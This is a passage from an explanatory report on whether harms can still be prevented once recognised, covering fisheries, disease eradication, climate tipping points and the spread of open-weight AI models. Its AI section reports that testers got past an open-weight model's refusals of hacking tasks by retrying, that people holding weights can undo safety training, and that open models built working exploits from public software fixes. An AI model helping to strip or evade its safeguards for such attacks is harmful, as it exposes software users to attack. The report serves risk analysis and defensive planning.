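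Recent figures suggest that many fish stocks can recover under good management. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the reported catch, were growing on average. US law generally gives managers ten years to rebuild a stock if its biology allows, and they rebuilt 50 stocks between 2000 and 2023. But the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks classed 35.5% as overfished. More than 90% of stocks in the northeast Pacific were at sustainable levels, compared with about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

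Those differences don't prove that management caused the recoveries, because regions also differ in wealth, species and the number of countries sharing the sea. But people understood the remedy everywhere, and applied it much better in some regions than in others. For most overfished stocks, neglect therefore seems a greater danger than having already run out of time to act.

### Disease eradication campaigns

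People have also tried to eradicate several diseases worldwide, with very different results. Doctors knew the cause of each disease below and had a treatment, a vaccine or an insecticide that worked against it.

| Disease | Main campaign | Could it persist unnoticed? | Did vaccination or cure give lasting protection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1967 to 1977 | Rarely | Yes, for years | Eradicated |
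| Rinderpest, a cattle disease | 1994 to 2011 | Rarely | Yes, for life | Eradicated |
| Yaws | 1952 to 1964 | Yes, in people without symptoms | No | Fell by about 95%, then returned |
| Hookworm | From 1909 | Yes, in mild cases and in soil | No | Still widespread |
| Malaria | 1955 to 1969 | Yes, in people without symptoms | No | Eliminated in some countries only |

Smallpox was eradicated, although judging by the California weeds it should have been too old and widespread. It had killed people for many centuries and still infected 10 to 15 million a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred only ten years later.

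Smallpox was easier to eradicate than many diseases because the virus could not persist unnoticed. Patients developed an unmistakable rash, usually before they infected anyone else. Within weeks they had either died or recovered with lasting immunity, and the virus didn't live in animals. Health workers could therefore stop it by finding patients and vaccinating the people around them. Rinderpest also depended on a continuous chain of new infections, and one vaccination protected cattle for life. Wild animals caught it too, but it generally died out among them once the cattle were immune.

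Yaws, a bacterial disease that causes skin sores and can deform bones, looked even easier to eliminate, because one injection of penicillin usually cured it. Health teams treated about 50 million people, but they missed many who carried the bacteria without symptoms and fell ill later. There could be several of these carriers for every patient with sores. When the campaign wound down and local clinics took over, the disease came back from these latent infections.

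Hookworm is a parasite that enters through bare feet and lives in the gut. Campaigners funded by the Rockefeller family set out to eradicate it from the American South in 1909 and later worked in dozens of countries. Their drugs expelled the worms, but patients who went home to contaminated soil caught them again. The lasting remedy was toilets, shoes and higher incomes, which took decades to spread.

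The malaria campaign relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Sri Lanka cut its cases to 17 in 1963 and then stopped most of the spraying. In 1968 and 1969 it had more than half a million cases. People could carry the parasite without feeling ill, one species of the parasite could lie dormant in the liver, and mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT. The campaign had far more money than the smallpox programme, so a lack of funds alone doesn't explain the difference in their results.

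Biology doesn't fully explain these outcomes either. More than thirty countries did eliminate malaria between 1950 and 1978, mostly in places with cooler climates, more money or better health services. Smallpox campaigners had help from both the United States and the Soviet Union. Five diseases are too few to separate these influences, and reasons for an outcome are easy to find afterwards. In 1965 the biologist René Dubos predicted that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves, but smallpox was eradicated within twelve years.

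An optimist can fairly reply that the yaws and malaria campaigners never fully understood the problem, because they knew how to cure a patient or kill a mosquito but not how to eradicate the disease. But they could hardly have learned the difference without attempting eradication. This fits Rittel and Webber's view that people often come to understand a problem only by trying to solve it.

### Technological risks

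Technologies are harder to compare because nobody has a full list of the risks they created. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson relies on his own judgement of several decades of cases. For each kind of risk, he considers whether people knew enough to choose a response and whether they had the power to carry it out.

He thinks people have generally managed risks well when the mechanism of harm is familiar, even if the technology is new. A new engine may work in an unfamiliar way, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do. Regulators often act late because companies first sell millions of dirty cars, but the case for control grows stronger as pollution increases and cleaner engines become available.

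Parson's second group includes nuclear power and civil aviation. Engineers can't foresee every accident in such complex systems, so they build in several layers of protection. A fairly small number of skilled organisations run the reactors and airlines, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. His third group covers extreme risks from scientific research, such as early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers knew little about the danger, but funding agencies could pause the work. Parson admits that the good outcomes here may have been luck.

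People have had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as CFCs destroying ozone. Collingridge's dilemma applies to these cases, and industry owners can also exploit any remaining scientific doubt. Parson leaves climate change out of this group because scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century.

Two other kinds of risk are hard to regulate because they depend heavily on people's choices. The effects of smartphones on road safety, for example, depend on what drivers do with them, and governments can't easily watch every driver. Parson also includes loosely defined technologies, such as nanotechnology and AI, where one name covers many different activities, so a rule for the whole category may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

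Parson says that these groups overlap and don't cover every case. They also predict a slow, bitter argument better than they predict failure. Parson counts CFCs among the difficult cases, but governments acted on them. Asbestos, by contrast, was a familiar danger for decades before Britain banned it. His classification gives too little weight to how much the owners of an industry stand to lose.

He adds a condition to his more hopeful examples. Letting pollution grow and then catching up counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that it doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. Late rules on exhaust can still succeed, as the end of leaded petrol did for children born afterwards. But a collapsed fishery may take decades to recover after fishing stops, and an extinct species cannot recover at all.

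## Climate change: which parts are already too late

Scientists understood how carbon dioxide could warm the Earth long before governments recognised climate change as a problem.

### From Arrhenius to the climate treaty

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 °C. He thought this would take many centuries, and later wrote that people in cold countries would benefit.

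In 1965 a panel of scientists told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was making the Earth reflect more sunlight, for instance by scattering bright particles over the oceans, and they didn't suggest burning less fuel.

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming. The IPCC's current best estimate is 3 °C, the middle of that range. Verner Suomi wrote in the panel's foreword that the oceans would delay visible warming, so a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

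In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Governments set up the IPCC later that year and signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. It is therefore reasonable to date recognition of the problem to between 1988 and 1992, and to count the earlier reports as warnings.

By a rough calculation, a fifty-year phase-out of carbon dioxide emissions starting in 1988 would probably have kept warming well below 1.5 °C. The world was then about 0.6 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and people were emitting about 27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that every 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries had cut emissions in equal steps to zero by 2038,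 they would have emitted another 675 billion tonnes and added about 0.34 °C, plus some warming from other greenhouse gases. The same phase-out starting now would add about 0.54 °C to a world that is already 1.4 °C warmer.

People recognised climate change in time to prevent most of the warming, but then neglected it. Since 1988, they have released more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in all of history before then. Deutsch's remark that it was too late before anyone knew about the problem is true of some sea-level rise, but not of most of the warming.

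In 1988, countries already had affordable ways to cut some of their emissions, though there was no good way to make steel or fly aircraft without fossil fuels. France had moved most of its electricity supply to nuclear power in about fifteen years, and every country could have wasted less fuel. Solar panels cost many times what they do now, but they became cheap largely because governments paid people to install them, and governments could have started doing so on a large scale much sooner.

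### Which goals are still within reach

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since preindustrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Researchers expect carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) calls this the first annual drop since 2020, but attributes it partly to the war in Iran, which made oil expensive. Emissions will probably rebound when oil prices fall. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2025, as CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) also reports.

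UNEP projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1 °C if they also meet their net-zero targets. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put warming under the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5 °C. The projection rose because the United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and because researchers raised their figures for past emissions.

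Some goals are already out of reach, but others are not.

| Goal | Is there still time? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep warming below 1.5 °C throughout | No | Countries can't cut emissions fast enough |
| Stop further warming | Yes | Warming roughly stops at net-zero carbon dioxide emissions |
| Return to 1.5 °C by 2100 | Perhaps | It requires deep cuts and a huge amount of carbon removal |
| Stop the sea rising this century | No | Oceans and ice respond over centuries |
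| Limit the eventual rise to a few metres | Probably | It depends on how warm the world gets, and for how long |
| Save species that are still alive | For many of them | Each has its own closing time |

People can emit about 150 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide before warming exceeds 1.5 °C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate. If they cut emissions steadily, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within that limit. Even UNEP's fastest pathway cuts total greenhouse gas emissions by only 45% between 2025 and 2035. The 1.5 °C goal is therefore already out of reach, several years before the world passes that level.

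### What happens after emissions stop

Past carbon dioxide emissions have not locked in a great deal of further warming. The oceans are still catching up with the heat the gas traps, so the Earth would warm much more if the amount in the air stayed constant. But if emissions stopped, that amount would fall because oceans and plants would go on absorbing carbon dioxide, just as the bathtub in the accumulation experiments keeps draining after someone turns off the tap. The resulting cooling would roughly offset the delayed warming.

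In 2020, MacDougall and colleagues used 18 climate models to test how temperatures would change after carbon dioxide emissions ended. Fifty years after emissions ended, the temperature change in the models ranged from −0.36 to +0.29 °C and averaged close to zero. So every tonne that people don't emit prevents a little warming, however late they start cutting emissions. But the warming that has already happened would last for many centuries unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air.

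Sea level responds much more slowly, because seawater keeps expanding as heat spreads into the deep ocean, and ice sheets take centuries to adjust to a warmer climate. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the sea would rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stopped at 1.5 °C, by 2 to 6 metres at 2 °C, and by 19 to 22 metres at 5 °C. It is too late to prevent the sea from rising, but people can still avoid most of the rise projected at 5 °C by limiting warming.

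People can also adapt, if they have enough money and suitable land. The Dutch have lived below sea level behind dykes for centuries. A coral atoll is much harder to protect because seawater comes up through the porous rock. According to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, UNEP expects another 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific. Some islanders may have to leave before the sea covers their homes, because salt water will have ruined their wells.

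Later cooling can't bring back extinct species. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived only on a low island near the northern end of the Great Barrier Reef. Repeated seawater flooding destroyed most of the plants it ate, and nobody has seen one since 2009. The IPCC estimates that 3% to 14% of the land species it assessed will probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5 °C of warming, and 3% to 29% at 3 °C. Conservationists can sometimes save a species at the last moment, as they did the California condor, but they couldn't give that much attention to thousands of species at once.

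### How long a system can stay above its threshold

The 1.5 °C limit is a political target, so nothing in particular happens at that temperature. But some parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets, forests and ocean currents, seem to have thresholds of their own. If warming stays above a system's threshold, the system eventually moves to a different state, which researchers call tipping, and may stay there even if the world cools.

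*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) explains why a system can pass its threshold without being lost, if it returns below the threshold soon enough. Food in a freezer that loses power survives if the power comes back in time, and a large, full freezer can go without power for longer than a small one. Similarly, a slow system can survive a period above its threshold that would tip a fast one.

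How long it can survive depends on how far the temperature goes above the threshold and how far it later comes back down. For a symmetrical rise and fall, a system escapes tipping if

χ < 16 τ²/t²

Here χ (chi) is the peak overshoot divided by the distance from the threshold down to the final temperature, and t is the time spent above the threshold. The system's recovery time, τ (tau), is roughly how long it takes to recover from a small disturbance at the final temperature.

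Suppose a system has a threshold of 2 °C and the world eventually settles at 1.5 °C, which is 0.5 °C below it. If warming peaks at 2.5 °C, the overshoot is also 0.5 °C, so χ is 1. The condition becomes t² < 16τ², so the system can spend up to four recovery times above its threshold. If warming peaks at 4 °C, the overshoot is four times as large, at 2 °C, so χ is 4 and the time available halves to two recovery times.

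Systems that recover slowly can spend much longer above their thresholds. In this example, a system that takes 100 years to recover could spend 400 years above its threshold at the lower peak, but one that takes 5 years could spend only 20. The world must also cool to below the threshold before a system can regain its old state.

### Ice sheets and forests

Ritchie and colleagues checked the formula against simple models of four systems and found that it agreed well with them. Their model ice cap had a threshold of 2 °C of warming, but it survived a peak of 3 °C if warming settled at 1.5 °C in less than 400 years. The Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon had higher thresholds but could survive only years or decades above them.

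Two of the simulations show how fast and slow systems differ. In one, warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The ice cap disappeared, but the forest survived because warming never reached its threshold. In the other, warming peaked at 5 °C but settled at 1.5 °C after 120 years, and the ice cap survived while the forest died back. Fast systems such as the forest therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, while slow ones such as the ice cap limit the level at which it can safely settle.

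In *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) applied the method to many more systems, using thresholds and tipping times from a 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. If warming settled at 2 °C, four to seven systems would probably tip. If it reached 2 °C but spent only 100 years above 1.5 °C, the number would fall to between two and four. All the systems might avoid tipping if warming stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 °C.

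That result uses only the central estimate for each system. If a threshold is lower than its central estimate, or a system tips faster, 30 years may be too long. The calculation also assumes that warming rises and falls symmetrically and that all thresholds have the same simple mathematical form. It leaves out most of the ways one system can push another over its threshold, such as meltwater from Greenland weakening an ocean current.

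More elaborate models can't settle the matter yet. Ritchie and colleagues called for tests in more complex models, but Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points* that even the most comprehensive ones are unreliable guides to tipping because the important processes happen on too small a scale for them to represent accurately. It seems secure that duration matters, but the specific numbers of years seem uncertain.

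A system can also do a lot of harm without tipping. In the 2025 calculation, the Greenland ice sheet doesn't tip until warming has exceeded 1.5 °C for more than 10,000 years. But long before then, it could lose enough ice to flood many coastal cities.

### Whether people could bring the temperature down

All of this helps only if people can cool the world again. In UNEP's fastest pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. If the world passes 1.5 °C around 2030 and returns to it around 2100, even this pathway would keep it above that level for about 70 years, 40 years longer than the 30-year limit, although the peak would be well below 2.5 °C.

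To follow the pathway, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030, but their pledges add up to a cut of 5% to 8%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, a little over 4 billion tonnes a year, and store it permanently. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests, which can burn down and release the carbon. Machines and other newer methods account for a tiny fraction of the current total.

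In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues warned against relying on temperatures coming back down after an overshoot. The climate may warm more than expected for a given amount of carbon dioxide, so net-zero emissions might not lower temperatures as planned. To guard against this, people would need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes more carbon dioxide, and they may not have enough land, energy or money to do so. The researchers also point out that a town deciding how high to build its sea wall gains little from the prospect of a cooler climate many decades later.

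According to the 2021 models, the four systems could survive a peak of 4 °C if the world returned to 1.5 °C within 100 years. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, calculated that this would mean removing more than 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 50% faster than people were emitting it. That is nearly twenty times what UNEP's pathway requires. Returning from 1.8 °C is a very hard engineering problem, but returning from 4 °C in a century looks close to impossible.

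The hope of a return could also weaken efforts to cut emissions. Karsten Haustein, at the Climate Service Center Germany, feared that the 2021 paper would encourage delay. *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), by the research group Climate Analytics, made a similar complaint about UNEP's first report on overshoot, partly because that report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. The fear is reasonable, but it would be strange to hide that a shorter overshoot is safer. Ritchie's formula gives people a reason to start cutting emissions now, since slower cuts make the overshoot higher and longer.

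### Coral reefs

Warm-water coral reefs respond to warming within years, so they cannot last long above their temperature threshold. In October 2025, researchers from 23 countries announced that the reefs were passing it, which would make them the first large part of the Earth system to pass a tipping point. *World reaches first climate tipping point* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2025) reports their finding that extensive reefs "as we know them" will be lost unless people reverse global warming, though small refuges may survive.

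The researchers' central estimate of the reefs' threshold is 1.2 °C, within a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the chance that reefs will tip at more than 99% even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C. This undermines Ritchie's hopeful result for corals, which relies on a 2022 assessment that put their threshold at 1.5 °C. If the threshold is 1.2 °C, a return to 1.5 °C would still leave warming above it.

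The coral researchers are more cautious than the headlines. "We're not saying everything is now lost," McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta wrote in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025). They had held back from making the claim in 2023, although warming was already above 1.2 °C. Warming then exceeded 1.5 °C for a year, and a global bleaching event exposed more than 80% of reefs to dangerous heat. They think reefs could still avoid irreversible loss if warming fell back below 1.2 °C after a short overshoot.

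Other coral scientists dispute the claim. Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen (2026), in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, argue that the thresholds are uncertain, and that overconfident predictions damage trust in scientists and make conservation less likely. The two sides disagree mainly about whether corals can adapt.

Scientists usually measure heat stress on corals in degree heating weeks, the number of degrees above a stress temperature multiplied by the number of weeks. If stress begins at 28 °C, an eight-week heatwave at 29 °C amounts to 8 degree heating weeks. Climate models suggest that reefs will suffer at least that much nearly every year by 2100, even if warming stops at 2 °C. But these projections keep the stress temperature at its historical level. If corals adapted so that stress began at 28.5 °C, the same heatwave would amount to only 4 degree heating weeks.

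Vogt-Vincent (2026) says corals already survive heat that killed many of them half a century ago. He and his colleagues included evolution in their models and found that reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stayed within 2 °C. Experiments partly support this. Christopher Jury, who kept experimental reefs in Hawaii, told Mongabay that a global collapse of reefs might still be avoidable if countries came close to the Paris targets and also controlled pollution and destructive fishing (*Coral reefs could survive climate change but in altered state, study says*, 2024).

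Surveys of living reefs don't yet show which of these views is right. *See How Much Corals Have Declined in Just 40 Years* (Hobson, 2026) reports that hard corals have declined by nearly 10% in the past 40 years. This loss is serious but far from a collapse, and it doesn't rule out a much faster decline as heatwaves become more frequent.

The dispute is partly about different goals. Vogt-Vincent expects the mix of species to change and reef-building to suffer severely, with a worse outlook in the Atlantic. The other side expects some refuges to survive. It is probably too late to keep reefs as they were in 1980, but enough coral can probably still be kept alive for reefs to regrow later, though people whose fishing depends on healthy reefs may not live to see it.

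### Early warnings from natural fluctuations

Governments could plan better if they knew when a system was approaching its threshold. A system near its threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances. As a result, each year's value in the record becomes more like the previous year's (higher autocorrelation), and the fluctuations become larger (higher variance).

In a simple model, random shocks hit a system every year, and a share *a* of any disturbance remains a year later. The variance is then proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). If the share that remains rises from 50% to 90%, this expression rises from 1.33 to 5.26, so the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no stronger.

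The same signs can have other causes. Fluctuations also grow if the shocks become stronger. Ships in the 1870s measured the temperature in far fewer places than buoys and satellites do now, so a change in measurement methods can look like a change in the ocean.

### Forecasting the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice dilute the surface water in the north and make it less likely to sink. Less sinking weakens the current, which then brings less salt north and weakens the sinking further. A collapse of the circulation would make winters in northwestern Europe much harsher and disrupt the rains that West African farmers depend on.

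In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen used early-warning signs to predict when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. They found rising variance and autocorrelation in these temperatures. Assuming that the circulation was moving steadily towards a threshold, they estimated that it would get there around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

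Even if the method is right, that range is too wide to show whether there is still time to prevent a collapse. If countries needed 30 years to reach net-zero emissions, and doing so were enough, the latest they could usefully start would be somewhere between 1995 and 2065.

Critics think the uncertainty is much larger. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other ways of inferring the current's strength. Their estimates of the collapse date ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that historical data can't support a prediction of this kind, which seems right. The circulation may still be at risk. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its threshold somewhere between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming, and the world has already warmed by roughly 1.4 °C.

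Newer research on the Atlantic overturning circulation is mixed. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including four times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. The circulation weakened in all of them but didn't stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined model runs that continued beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These percentages are rough because few research groups have run their models that long, but they suggest that lower emissions reduce the risk without removing it.

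Global Tipping Points can't rule out that the Atlantic overturning circulation has already passed its threshold. It also reports that in many models, the deep winter mixing that drives the circulation collapses in the North Atlantic before 2050. In Drijfhout's simulations, the circulation shut down only some decades after the mixing collapsed. So the last chance to prevent a shutdown may pass while the circulation is still running and Europe's winters are still mild.

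## Whether the spread of capable AI models can be reversed

People can't take back an AI model once its developer has published it, whereas they can remove carbon dioxide from the air, though only slowly and at great cost. The model behind a chatbot is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and customers use these closed models over the internet. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can copy, run and alter.

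### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

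To recall a published model, people would have to find and delete every copy, including those on private computers that nobody else can inspect. One missed copy could start the spread again. The spread of a popular model is therefore irreversible in the sense used here, because nobody could undo it, however much they spent.

A capable AI model may become less dangerous even after it has spread. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to criminals once programmers have repaired most of the flaws it can find. So the danger depends a lot on how long people have to prepare before a capability becomes freely available.

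### How fast the cost of a capability falls

A ban on publishing model weights would only delay the spread, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to chips that provide more computing per dollar and algorithms that need less computing for the same result. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

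Pilz and colleagues report that computing per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The second rate is less certain for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for these models halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If hardware improved at the same rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would fall to $1 million in 2.3 to 4.9 years.

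Estimates of the cost of using a model differ far more. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a calculation by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Three years ago, performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process. It now costs about $0.40, a 3.7-fold fall each year. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. A job that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 in three years at Mozilla's rate, but less than two cents at the 40-fold rate.

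The choice of test and period explains part of the disagreement. Prices also depend on how much profit a company takes, so they are an imperfect measure of cost. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for a closed model released five months earlier. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for a closed model released four months earlier. The price fell 45-fold in the first comparison and 2.5-fold in the second, over similar periods. Capabilities are clearly getting cheaper, but nobody can reliably predict when criminals will be able to afford a particular one.

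### Why the leading companies stay ahead

In Pilz and colleagues' model, cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and those who could already afford it get a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach and the cost falls by a factor of 3.5 a year. After two years, a company with $8 million can reach it, and after four years, so can a group with $700,000. But a company that spends $100 million two years in gets a model that would have cost $1.2 billion at the start. The biggest spenders therefore tend to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They can also use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before criminals with weaker models do.

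This advantage has limits. If performance reaches a ceiling, smaller developers catch up, as they did with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A better model may also be little help in fields that favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

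Leading AI companies can also give their advantage away. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it, and a capability that would have taken years to spread can spread immediately.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. UK AISI used short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

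Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a newer estimate by Mozilla, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more, one based on hacking and the other on questions about assembling IKEA furniture. HeadTopics' Japanese-language summary *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports another by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who tracks a combined score.

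| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
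| Raschka, in HeadTopics, December 2026 | A combined score | About 2 to 6 months |

It isn't clear whether the delay is shrinking. UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four.

The general estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

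Another limitation is that all these figures give the age of a closed model when an open one matched it, while defenders need to know when open models will match the newest closed one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

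Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That conclusion was probably premature for the strongest tools. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

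Hardware delays some users further. Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so few people who download it can run it themselves. The rest can rent access from a company that hosts it, but that company can watch for misuse. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A well-funded gang may therefore get a new capability several months before a teenager with a gaming computer does.

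### What defenders can finish in time

In the timing condition, recognition can come when people first see a capability in a closed model, and the time to prepare ends when an open-weight model can do the same. If the open-weight model comes five months later, any defence that takes less than five months to prepare can be ready in time, provided people start at once.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows how much one organisation can do. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At the old rate of about 30 a month, the same work would have taken about 14 months, missing a five-month deadline by nine. Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

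A software fix protects only the people who install it. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla explains that it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to update. But the fix itself can show attackers where the flaw was. Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic warns that leading models have largely removed this obstacle. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Once a fix is public, users' safety depends on how quickly they get the update, and the delay before open models catch up with closed ones no longer protects them.

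Organisations with old equipment are worse off. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace scanners whose software it can't update. Even if it orders new ones on the day a closed model reveals the danger, it will miss a five-month deadline by seven months. It could still disconnect the scanners from the internet within weeks, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Biological defences can take longer still. In 2020, companies took about eleven months to go from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to an authorised vaccine, which was exceptionally fast. If a biological capability spread as quickly as hacking ability seems to, people could not count on developing a new vaccine in time and would have to rely on defences they had already prepared, such as stockpiles of protective masks.

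### Adapting to capabilities that have already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on models will become less effective as training gets cheaper. Governments would have to oversee ever smaller developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens, which would be impractical and undesirable. Safeguards also fail because some developers leave them out, users remove them, and weights can leak. In 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began offering them to researchers on request.

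They therefore want society to reduce the harm that AI does even if the technology spreads. People can intervene at three points. If a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, so the criminal can email fewer people (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who has access to sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones to make stolen files less useful (remedy).

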